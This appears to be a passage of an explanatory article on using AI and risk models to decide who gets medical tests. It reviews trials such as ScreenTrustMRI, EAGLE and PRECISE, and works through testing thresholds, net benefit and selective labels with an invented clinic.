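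The outcome apparently excludes the 36 cancers that the extra MRI itself found. Three of these had reached the lymph nodes, and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more, so counting them would have put the MRI group's rate well above 4.8. Excluding them is defensible, because the MRI probably found these tumours sooner than the woman or her next mammogram would have. But the low rate then doesn't mean that only 3 women in the MRI group had a large tumour or one that had spread.

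#### False alarms, cost and survival

In the interim report, which gives the fullest account of what the scans led to, radiologists called back 95 of the 559 women scanned, and 71 of them had a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 36 women and no cancer in 35. The remaining 24 women called back had findings that doctors could not locate for a biopsy, and most were still having follow-up scans when the report came out. Up to 59 women, or 11% of those scanned, therefore had a false alarm.

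Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. Ordinary screening in Sweden finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, while the MRIs found it in 64 of every 1,000. By this rough calculation, the cost per cancer found was similar. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers still want a proper study of cost-effectiveness.

Nobody knows yet whether the extra scans save lives, because the follow-up is too short to compare deaths and some of the cancers they found might never have caused harm. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a separate study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. ScreenTrustMRI reduced a related outcome, but that outcome included interval cancers of any stage.

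The researchers suggested that radiologists could take a second look at every high-scoring mammogram, which would be cheaper than an MRI, and planned a study to test this. Looking back, they could see subtle signs of cancer on some of the mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. But a second look would probably miss some cancers. In 16 of the 36 cancers, the masking or underlying-risk score was higher than the score for visible signs, so there may have been little for a radiologist to see. The trial had no group that got a second look instead of an MRI, so we can't tell how many of the MRIs were necessary.

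The trial of AISmartDensity took place at one hospital, with mammography machines from one manufacturer, and two radiologists read all the MRIs, so another hospital would have to test the software before relying on it. Regulators have not approved it for clinical use. The researchers developed the software themselves. Two of them also co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging, according to Хусаинов in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*.

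### Whether the score beats breast density

All the women in the randomized comparison had a high AI score. The trial therefore shows that MRI helps such women, but not that selecting women by score works better than another method. The obvious alternative is to select them by breast density, the proportion of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue hides tumours on a mammogram and raises the risk of cancer. The European Society of Breast Imaging already recommends extra MRI for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts.

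The evidence for using breast density to direct testing comes from DENSE, a Dutch trial that Bakker, de Lange and colleagues describe in *Supplemental MRI Screening for Women with Extremely Dense Breast Tissue*. They randomly assigned 40,373 women with extremely dense breasts and normal mammograms to an MRI invitation or to mammography alone. The interval cancer rate was 2.5 per 1,000 screenings in the invited group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the mammography-only group.

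| | ScreenTrustMRI | DENSE |
|---|---|---|
| How women qualified | High AI score | Extremely dense breasts |
| Age | Mostly 40–74 | 50–75 |
| Women randomized | 1,315 | 40,373 |
| Accepted the invitation | 34%, before randomization | 59%, after randomization |
| Cancers found per 1,000 MRIs | 64.4 | 16.5 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 37.9% | 17.4% |
| False alarms per 1,000 MRIs | Up to 106 | 79.8 |
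| False alarms per cancer found | Up to 1.6 | 4.8 |

The Swedish MRIs found nearly four times as many cancers per scan. Better selection is a likely reason, but the trials also differed in country, age range, equipment and radiologists. The women who joined ScreenTrustMRI may have been unusually worried about cancer and perhaps at higher risk, since 19% of those scanned had a relative with a history of breast cancer.

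Outcomes among women who did not have an MRI are better evidence for the score, because they don't depend on how well anyone read the scans. For MRI to cut interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000, the rate without it must have been at least 19.4 per 1,000, about four times the rate in the DENSE group that had only mammograms. Within the Swedish population, Gudmundsson reports just under 3 early detection failures per 1,000 women with lower scores, compared with 26 per 1,000 high-scoring women without an MRI. The score clearly separates women at higher and lower risk, but these results don't directly compare it with density.

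Choosing women by AISmartDensity score and choosing them by extreme breast density would select largely different groups. Of the 4,103 women whom AISmartDensity selected in the interim report, only 682 had extremely dense breasts. Another 4,833 women had extremely dense breasts but lower scores. They did not get an MRI as part of the trial, so it is unknown how many cancers MRI would have found in them. To compare the two methods, researchers would have to offer MRI to women chosen by each method in the same screening programme.

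The Swedish trial's advantage over DENSE is smaller when women who decline the invitation are counted. Hall reports that the researchers compared their reduction of 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE, but the Swedish figure comes from women who had already agreed to take part. If only 34% of high-scoring women accept an invitation and the rest gain nothing, the reduction is about 7 per 1,000 women invited. The equivalent figure in DENSE is 2.5, so the advantage falls from nearly five times to between two and three times. More women might accept in a routine programme, where accepting would guarantee a scan instead of a 50% chance of one.

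A programme would also find fewer cancers per scan after its first round, because the first MRI catches tumours that have built up over several years. In DENSE, MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans in the first round and 5.8 in the second, according to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*. Each woman in ScreenTrustMRI had only one MRI, so a hospital that budgeted on 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in every round would overestimate how many it would find.

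Even if further testing found every cancer among the high-scoring women, ordinary screening would still miss many cancers in the other women. If all 4,555 high-scoring women had the rate seen in the group without MRI, they would have about 120 early detection failures. The other women have a much lower rate, but would have about 160 failures because there are roughly 55,000 of them.

### Echocardiograms after an AI-read ECG

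In ScreenTrustMRI, the researchers invited women directly for the scan. In the ECG trials, doctors received a prediction and could ignore it, so these trials are a better guide to what happens when a hospital adds a tool to ordinary care.

The largest trial is EAGLE, which the Mayo Clinic ran with 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Its algorithm uses an ECG to predict whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The trial defined low as 50% or less. Drugs can treat the condition, but many people have it without symptoms. The researchers randomized whole teams, because a doctor who got alerts about some patients might start to treat the others differently.

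Over eight months, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG. The algorithm read all of them, but only teams in the intervention group got the results. When a result was positive, the doctor received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and then reminders if she neither ordered one nor gave a reason, as *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes. The results appeared in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021):

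| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| All patients: had an echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Flagged patients (6% of the total): new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Flagged patients: had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |

Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports this as five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. Only about three of the five came from flagged patients, because they made up 6% of all patients and their diagnosis rate rose by 5 percentage points, which adds about three diagnoses per 1,000. Doctors had no reason from the tool to scan unflagged patients, so the other two may be due to chance, or doctors in the intervention group may have become more alert to the condition in general.

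Despite the emails and reminders, half of the flagged patients in the intervention group, about 350 people, had no echocardiogram. Among all flagged patients who were scanned, around 39% got a diagnosis. The rate among the unscanned patients was probably lower, because doctors may have had good reasons not to scan some of them, such as a recent normal scan or a terminal illness. But if it was even half as high, about 70 flagged people with a weak heart went undiagnosed. A hospital that expects the accuracy advertised by the algorithm's developer should allow for these missed diagnoses.

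The results also show why a hospital should not use the same algorithm to cancel echocardiograms. Roughly four in ten of the new diagnoses in the intervention group were in patients the algorithm had not flagged, whose doctors had ordered a scan for some other reason.

#### A hospital trial with a different result

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool on 13,631 inpatients under the care of non-cardiologists at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The researchers randomized patients by medical record number, and doctors saw an on-screen alert when a patient in the intervention group had a high-risk ECG.

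New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, close to the gain in EAGLE. But doctors did not scan more people. Of the flagged patients, 231 of 629 in the intervention group had an echocardiogram, compared with 248 of 583 in the control group. Among those scanned, 34.2% of the intervention group and 20.2% of the control group had a low ejection fraction.

It isn't obvious why alerting every doctor with a flagged patient would lead to fewer scans that found more disease. Tsai and colleagues found that 29.3% of flagged patients in the intervention group saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% in the control group. The cardiologists may have been better at choosing which flagged patients to scan. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

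The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so what they learned from alerts could have affected their care of patients without alerts, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The trial excluded people with a low ejection fraction on record only if the result was from the past 180 days, so some of the "new" diagnoses could have been older ones that nobody had followed up. Finding those patients again may still help them, but it is not the same as finding unknown disease.

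The alert increased new diagnoses most among patients with an ejection fraction between 31% and 40%, where the rate more than doubled. It made no clear difference for the mildest cases, between 41% and 50%. This pattern is reassuring because doctors have a clearer reason to start treatment when the heart is weaker. Deaths within 30 days were similar, at 4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without, but a month is far too short for earlier treatment of heart failure to show an effect.

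#### The trials taken together

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial with a smaller trial of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. It estimates that an AI-read ECG raises the number of new diagnoses by 36%, with a plausible range of 12% to 64%. A hospital would have to screen about 204 patients to find one extra case.

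The Nigerian trial provides little evidence about using predictions to direct testing, because its protocol required an echocardiogram at the start for every woman in the intervention group, whatever her ECG looked like. Any extra diagnoses could have come from scanning the whole group rather than from the predictions. Ahmed and colleagues therefore exclude the trial from their estimate for echocardiogram orders, but they include it in their estimate for diagnoses. It contributes few of the patients in that estimate, so the two larger trials largely determine the result.

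The article's figures for yield also need correcting. It reports that about 19.5% of flagged EAGLE patients who had the scan had a low ejection fraction. That is the share among all flagged patients, scanned or not. Among those scanned, the share was about twice as high. The article's text also describes the evidence for extra diagnoses as highly certain, but its summary table rates the certainty as low, partly because the doctors knew which patients had AI results. The low rating seems harsh for a measurement as objective as ejection fraction, but knowing about the alert does affect who gets measured.

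Ahmed and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026 and found no new trials of this kind. Two more, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, were under way but had not reported results. So the best evidence that doctors will act on these alerts, and find more disease when they do, still comes from two health systems.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show that patients benefit, and calls for trials that measure hospital admissions for heart failure, quality of life and survival. For now, estimates of long-term value rely on modelling. For example, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* takes the diagnoses from EAGLE and simulates what happens to the patients over the rest of their lives.

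### Deferring tests for chest pain

PRECISE is the main trial in which a prediction led doctors to hold back a test. Douglas, Nanna and colleagues (2023) report it in *Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing in Stable Symptomatic Patients With Suspected Coronary Artery Disease*. The trial included 2,103 patients at 65 sites in North America and Europe who had stable chest pain or similar symptoms that might come from narrowed heart arteries. Half had the usual testing, either a stress test or a catheterization.

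For the other half, doctors first calculated a minimal-risk score, using a simple statistical formula based on routine facts such as age, sex and smoking. Patients with minimal risk had no test unless they needed one later. The rest of this group had a CT scan of the heart's arteries. If the scan showed a narrowing that might matter, software could estimate from the images how much it reduced blood flow.

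The main outcome combined death, non-fatal heart attack, and catheterization that found no seriously narrowed artery. The last measures overtesting. Within about a year, 4.2% of patients under the new strategy had at least one of these events, compared with 11.3% under usual testing. Nearly all of the difference came from needless catheterizations, with 27 under the new strategy and 107 under usual testing.

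The CT scans account for much of the reduction in events. About a fifth of the patients (422) had a minimal-risk score, and Udelson, Kelsey and colleagues (2023) analysed them separately in *Deferred Testing in Stable Outpatients With Suspected Coronary Artery Disease*. One of the three events happened to 2 of the 214 whose doctors deferred testing, and to 13 of the 208 who had usual testing. The whole trial had 74 fewer events under the new strategy (44 instead of 118), so deferring tests accounts for about 11 of the 74. The other 63 came from patients whose scores were above minimal risk and who had a CT scan instead of the usual test.

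There were 13 heart attacks under the new strategy and 5 in the comparison group, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. Deaths numbered 5 and 7, respectively. Patients whose test was deferred had only 2 events of any kind, so they had at most 2 of the 13 heart attacks. If the excess is real, it came mainly from parts of the strategy other than deferring tests.

In PRECISE, nearly two-thirds of the patients whose test was deferred still had not had one by the end of follow-up. This is a real saving, and the evidence that it was safe is encouraging. But 214 patients followed for about a year are too few to rule out a rare harm, and missed artery disease can take much longer than that to cause a heart attack. The trial also compared deferring tests with doing them in patients the score had selected. Doctors might have chosen much the same patients by judgement alone, but the trial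 did not test this.

### Rules about appropriate imaging

Many hospitals already use software that checks scan orders against guidelines without predicting anything about the patient. The doctor enters the reason for the scan, and the software reports how appropriate the scan is under the guidelines. It checks only scans that doctors have already decided to order, so it can't find patients who need a scan that nobody has considered.

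Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, randomized 3,511 doctors and other providers at Aurora Health Care, a large US health system. Those in the intervention group saw an alert when they ordered an expensive scan that guidelines rated as probably inappropriate. Orders for such scans fell by 6%, but the total number of expensive scans did not change measurably.

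In *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests*, Dijk, Wollny and colleagues (2025) randomized 26 German hospital departments, some of which began showing doctors an appropriateness score for the scans they requested. The scores had no notable effect on how many requests were inappropriate.

The trials don't support a direct comparison between predictions and rules, because the rules were meant to discourage scans and most of the predictions were meant to encourage them. A doctor risks little by following a suggestion to scan, but she takes the blame if she cancels a scan she has just decided on and turns out to be wrong. PRECISE did reduce testing, but its protocol assigned patients to deferral, and the doctors had agreed to follow it. A minimal-risk score that only appeared beside an order might have had as little effect as the German scores.

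An ECG algorithm can give a doctor information about her patient that she could not have seen in the tracing, whereas an appropriateness rule mostly repeats guidance that she may already know and have decided against.

Language models could make the rules easier to apply, because doctors would not have to pick the reason for a scan from a menu. Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment with radiological guidelines*. A model read a short description of an emergency patient and matched it to a topic in the American College of Radiology's guidelines, which list suitable scans. Clinicians' choices for written cases agreed with the guidelines more often when they had the model's suggestions.

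That experiment tested whether clinicians can follow guidelines with help. It did not affect whether any patient had a scan, and the clinicians were not working in a busy emergency department. The trials by Doyle and Dijk show that little of such a gain may remain when doctors place real orders.

### What each extra test gained

The prompting trials can be put on a common footing by dividing the extra tests by what they gained:

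| Per 1,000 patients | Extra tests | Gain | Extra tests for each unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustMRI, women assigned to MRI | 843 MRIs | 21 fewer early detection failures | 40 |
| DENSE, women invited to MRI | 590 MRIs | 2.5 fewer interval cancers | 236 |
| EAGLE, flagged patients | 115 echocardiograms | 50 more diagnoses | 2.3 |
| Taiwanese trial, all patients | None | 4 more diagnoses | None |

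The echocardiograms seem far better value than the MRIs, but the gains differ in kind. A diagnosis of low ejection fraction helps only if the patient then gets effective treatment, and some of these patients would have been diagnosed a few months later anyway. Avoiding an early detection failure is a step closer to a health benefit, because it means a cancer was not found late. It is also easier to gain a diagnosis cheaply when the comparison group already has many scans. In EAGLE, 38% of flagged patients had an echocardiogram without any alert, whereas the Swedish screening programme offers no routine MRI.

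None of the four trials in the table showed that patients lived longer or felt better because of the tool, and for a hospital deciding whether to adopt one, that matters as much as these ratios. The trials also provide little evidence about patients outside them. If 843 extra MRIs fill a hospital's scanner, other people wait longer, and their delayed diagnoses would not appear in either group's results. This is less of a concern in the ECG trials, where the total number of scans barely changed, but doctors may have made room for flagged patients by scanning fewer of the others.

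## Setting the risk above which a test is ordered

Many models, unlike the ScreenTrustMRI score, predict a probability. With such a model, a clinic can calculate the risk above which the test is worth ordering. To do this, it needs to know how accurate the test is, what it costs, how much a patient gains if the test finds the disease, and how much harm and expense a false positive causes.

### Two thresholds

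The standard method comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) and uses two cut-offs, as the Swedish Prosigna model does. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, because finding the few cases would not justify the cost of the test and the harm from false positives. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing, because most of these patients need treatment and false negatives would leave some of them untreated. She should test only patients between the two thresholds.

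The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) does something similar in its guidelines for stable chest pain. They recommend deferring further testing if the estimated chance of a blocked heart artery is 5% or less, and doing a CT scan of the arteries if it is above 5% and up to 50%. According to PCRonline's *ESC Practice Guidelines 2024*, some patients whose new symptoms strongly suggest a blockage and come on with little exertion should go straight to catheterization.

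The number of tests depends on the model as well as the threshold. *Comparison of Risk Assessment Strategies* explains that the previous guidelines, from 2019, also let doctors defer imaging when a patient's estimated risk was below 5%. But the older model put only 19% of patients in this very-low-risk group, while the new one puts about half there. A hospital that switched models and kept the 5% rule could therefore scan far fewer people.

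### The threshold at an invented clinic

Suppose a clinic is deciding when to order a scan that costs $1,000 and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Finding a case is worth $20,000, which is the money value of the patient's health gain from treatment minus the cost of the treatment. A false positive costs $2,000 in follow-up tests, worry and unnecessary treatment. Nobody gets the treatment without a positive scan.

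For a patient whose risk is *p*, the scan finds disease with probability *p* × 0.9 and gives a false positive with probability (1 − *p*) × 0.1. Testing pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

*p* × 0.9 × 20,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 2,000

18,000*p* > 1,200 − 200*p*

*p* > 1,200 / 18,200 = 6.6%

The clinic should therefore order the scan for patients with a risk above about 6.6%. The threshold moves when any of the inputs changes:

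| Change at the clinic | Testing pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| The scan costs $2,000 | 12.1% |
| Treatment is half as effective, so a case found is worth $10,000 | 13.0% |
| A false positive costs $4,000 | 7.6% |
| The scan is free | 1.1% |

Halving the value of treatment raises the threshold about as much as doubling the price of the scan. The cost of a false positive affects the threshold less here, because only one in ten healthy patients gets one. Even a free scan is not worth doing for everybody, since at very low risk the false positives cost more than treating the few cases found is worth.

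This clinic has no upper threshold because it never treats without a positive scan. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) makes the same assumption about heart attacks, because a cardiologist has to see where an artery is blocked before putting in a stent (a small tube that holds it open). If the clinic could treat untested patients, with the same $20,000 gain for the sick and $2,000 loss for the healthy, the upper threshold would be 21% by the formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025). The range of risks that justify a scan would narrow as the scan's price rose, and would disappear at about $1,455. Above that price, it would be better to treat everyone with a risk above 9.1% and scan nobody.

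The calculation treats the scan's sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but many tests produce a score, and doctors can choose how high it must be to count as positive. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this choice leads to undertesting. If the clinic could read low-risk patients' scans more strictly, with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity, testing would be worthwhile at a risk of 6.2% or higher.

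Now suppose 1,000 patients come to the clinic and a well-calibrated model sorts them into four groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | Average net gain per patient scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | −$1,018 |
| 4% | 200 | 8 | −$472 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | $620 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 | $4,260 |

With a 6.6% threshold, the clinic scans the 200 patients in the bottom two rows, for a total gain of $415,200. It accepts that 14 of the 50 patients with the disease will not be scanned, because finding them would take 800 more scans.

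Testing can look worthwhile on average even when many of the tests are not. If the clinic also scanned the 4% group, it would still gain $320,800 overall, even though half of its scans lost money. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found this pattern in real tests for heart attack at a large US hospital. On average, the tests cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health economists would accept. But when the researchers used a model to separate patients by risk, they found that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

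### Net benefit and decision curves

A threshold also makes it possible to judge whether a model is worth using at all. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to do this with little more than the data on which researchers test the model. It relies on a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. Among the patients the model selects for the scan, those with the disease are true positives and those without it are false positives. The threshold already accounts for the scan's errors.

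The last term, the odds of the threshold, sets how much a needless scan counts relative to a correct selection. At the clinic, scanning a patient with the disease gains $17,000 on average ($18,000 minus the price of the scan), while scanning a patient without it loses $1,200. One correct selection therefore offsets about 14 needless scans, and the odds of 6.6% are about 1 to 14.

The model selects 36 patients with the disease and 164 without it, so its net benefit is 0.036 − 0.164 × 0.0706 = 0.0244. That is as good as finding 24 patients with the disease per 1,000 and scanning nobody else. The alternatives are to scan everyone or no one:

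| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | Threshold 2% | Threshold 6.6% | Threshold 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 30.6 | −17.1 | −80.6 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test by model | 36.7 | 24.4 | 16.3 |

A decision curve plots these numbers over a range of thresholds. At any threshold between 1% and 30%, this model does better than testing everyone or testing no one. Below 1% it selects everyone, and above 30% it selects no one, so it adds nothing. This assumes the predicted risks are right, and a poorly calibrated model can do worse than either policy.

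A model or marker with reasonable accuracy can still fail this comparison. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. If doctors used a new marker to decide whom to biopsy, they would biopsy 72 men and find 22 of the cancers. This would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the marker's net benefit is 16.4 per 100 men. The net benefit of biopsying everyone is 16.7, so using the marker is slightly harmful. It becomes useful only at thresholds above about 11%.

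If a model needs information that is expensive or risky to collect, the comparison should include that expense or risk. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through the extra procedure to find one case if the prediction were perfect. If a biopsy model required an MRI and the answer was 30, they would subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. That would cancel its entire benefit at the invented clinic. Models that use an existing ECG or mammogram avoid most of this deduction.

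Developers often leave out decision curves. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies reported one. A large comparison that did report one found that machine learning offered a modest gain over the established risk score.

#### Why the data cannot choose the threshold

The clinic first has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and then check whether the model helps at those thresholds. Readers sometimes see that a model does best at thresholds between, say, 30% and 40%, and conclude that patients whose risk is above 30% should have the test. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call this a frequent misunderstanding.

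Software can also find the cut-off that classifies the most patients correctly, but this treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. A cut-off of 31% produced the fewest errors and caught 88% of the cancers. The researchers then estimated that the benefit of catching a cancer was 16 times the harm of a false alarm, which gave a threshold of 6%. At that threshold the model caught 98% of the cancers, but its specificity fell from 85% to 61%.

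### When the number of scans is fixed

The 6.6% threshold assumes that the clinic can scan everyone above it. Many hospitals can't, and they instead take the patients with the highest predicted risks until the slots run out. With 200 slots per 1,000 patients, the invented clinic would scan the same people under either rule. The rules come apart when the mix of patients changes:

| Per 1,000 patients | Usual mix | Healthier mix | Sicker mix |
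|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% risk | 600, 200, 120, 80 | 800, 100, 60, 40 | 400, 200, 250, 150 |
| Scanned under the 6.6% threshold | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Gain under the threshold | $415,200 | $207,600 | $794,000 |
| Scanned under a top-20% rule | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Gain under the top-20% rule | $415,200 | $160,400 | $670,000 |

When patients are healthier, the top-20% rule gives half the slots to people at 4% risk, who lose more than they gain from being scanned. When patients are sicker, 200 people at 10% risk go without a scan under this rule, and 20 of them have the disease. The threshold rule avoids both problems, but the scanner must be able to handle anywhere from 100 to 400 patients. If it can't, a waiting list forms, and patients are scanned in the order they joined unless someone ranks them.

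A sensible compromise is to test patients in order of risk, highest first, until the slots run out or the risk falls below 6.6%. But patients arrive one at a time, so the clinic has to estimate from past patients which cut-off score will fill its slots. That estimate goes out of date as the mix of patients changes, and even in ScreenTrustMRI the cut-off selected a smaller share of women than it had in the development data.

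When scans are scarce, each needless one also does more harm, because it delays someone else's. Wynants and colleagues point out that false positives may deserve more weight where waiting lists are long. With only 80 slots, the clinic should give all of them to patients at 30% risk. Giving a slot to a patient at 10% risk instead would gain $620 but give up the $4,260 gained by scanning a patient at 30%.

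*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) proposes calculating the net benefit a model can achieve within such limits before a hospital starts to use it. Its example is a model for admission to an intensive care unit with three free beds. If the unit could convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, it would recover some of the lost benefit, but each false positive would cost more. The invented clinic could similarly add evening scans at $1,500 each. These would be worth ordering above a risk of 9.3%, so the clinic could offer them to the patients at 10%, though the gain would be only $120 per patient.

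A hospital may do more good by following up with patients after they leave than by paying for more test slots. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that prompted hospital staff to discuss future care with patients who might die within a year. Staff had limited time, and some patients went home before anyone could talk to them. The researchers estimated that follow-up after discharge would probably do more good than adding staff time in the hospital. A hospital whose model flags emergency patients for a scan may face the same choice, because many of them will leave before a slot is free.

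### Who sets the values

The 6.6% threshold depends on someone's judgement that finding a case is worth $20,000, and researchers have no agreed way to make such judgements. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that they lack one even for the simpler question of when to treat without further tests.

It may be easier to ask doctors how many patients they would test to find one with the disease. A threshold of 6.6% corresponds to about 15 patients. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy if the risk is below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one if the risk is above 20%. If the model has the highest net benefit at every threshold between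 5% and 20%, the clinic can use it without agreeing on a single threshold.

Whoever profits from the test shouldn't set the threshold alone. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor who gains personally from each test will order it at a lower risk than is best for society. If insurers paid the invented clinic $500 more than each scan cost, its own threshold would fall to 3.8%. It would then also scan the 200 patients at 4% risk, doubling the number of people scanned. A company that sells a model can suggest a threshold, but it doesn't know the hospital's prices or waiting times, and it may earn more if the model prompts more tests.

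The ESC's 28-member task force included patient representatives and heart surgeons. A hospital could form a similar but smaller group of doctors, patients and someone responsible for the scanner's budget, and ask it to write down the values it used to set the threshold. The group can then change the threshold when the price of the scan changes or a better treatment arrives.

Whoever sets the threshold may also want to limit missed diagnoses in each demographic group, which a single calculation doesn't do. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* describes an exercise in which researchers lowered a model's threshold one percentage point at a time until the model missed fewer infections than doctors did in every demographic group they examined. A rule like this protects groups for whom the model works badly, but it may cause more false positives for everyone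 else.

#### What individual patients want

A clinic-wide threshold is a default, and patients can reasonably disagree with it. *The threshold model revisited* criticizes the original threshold model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values. At the invented clinic, a patient who values finding the disease twice as highly as the clinic assumed would want the scan at any risk above 3.3%. Another, who dreads the scanner so much that she would pay $1,000 to avoid it, would want the scan only if her risk were above 12.1%. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend showing patients their predicted risk when there is time to discuss it. A label of "low risk" would not distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk.

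Some people also dislike not knowing how reliable the risk estimate is. According to *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, this dislike makes testing more attractive when the alternative is no treatment. A patient may have good reason for it if the model was trained on few people like her.

But wanting a test doesn't make it useful. *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities* (2026) notes that people commonly want tests even after learning that the tests have risks and no clinical benefit. Patients are the best judges of how much they fear the disease or the scanner, so a clinic should adjust the threshold for those fears. It has less reason to ignore the delay to another patient's scan, or the $1,000 price when other people are paying it.

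### High risk without high benefit

Some of the patients at highest risk are too frail for the treatment, so finding the disease is worth less to them than the $20,000 assumed so far for every patient who has it. Suppose a frail man at the clinic has a 30% risk, but treatment would be worth only $2,000 to him because an operation might kill him. Testing him is worthwhile only if his risk is above 60%. A healthier woman with an 8% risk would gain more from the scan, but a model that ranks patients by risk puts him far ahead of her. If he could not have the treatment at all, the scan could only cost money and do harm.

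One solution is to exclude such patients before applying the threshold. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people aged 80 or over, those with dementia or advanced cancer, and those in nursing homes or hospice care. These rules are easy to explain and check, but an age limit also excludes a fit 82-year-old, and hospital records often contain little information about frailty. Patients should be excluded only from tests meant to guide treatment they can't have. An ECG can still help doctors choose drugs for a frail patient with a suspected heart attack, even if they would never send him for a catheterization.

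The other solution is to predict the benefit. Vickers and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts a patient has a 20% risk of an event from one that predicts treatment will lower her risk by 2 percentage points. The second prediction is closer to what the clinic needs, but it is much harder to make because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Randomized trials can estimate the average effect, but they often exclude frail people.

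Based on trials, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed that a stent reduces the harm of a blocked artery by 25%, then used each patient's age and illnesses to estimate how many years of life that would save. A clinic could likewise replace the fixed $20,000 with an estimate for each patient and rank patients by expected gain. Older patients would then rank lower than younger ones at the same risk. Some people will find that unfair, so the group that sets the values should decide openly whether to do this.

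A low predicted risk can also understate the benefit of a test, because the model predicts only one disease. *Great debate* discusses this limitation of the ESC's chest-pain model, which predicts blocked arteries. The heart muscle can get too little blood even when the large arteries are clear, and the ESC says that more than half of people with suspected chronic coronary disease may have spasms or problems in the smaller vessels. A patient with a 3% risk of a blocked artery falls below the threshold for a CT scan, but she may still need a different test if her pain continues.

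## Learning from records in which only some patients were tested

The invented clinic's 6.6% threshold helps only if the model's predicted risks are roughly right. A model learns those risks from past patients' hospital records, which contain test results only for the patients doctors chose to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome that a model learns to predict.

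Suppose that 1,000 of the clinic's past patients look identical in its records. In person, 200 of them looked ill, and doctors scanned those 200 and nobody else. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the scan made no mistakes:

| | Scanned | Not scanned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| True risk | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Cases in the records | 60 | 0 | 60 |

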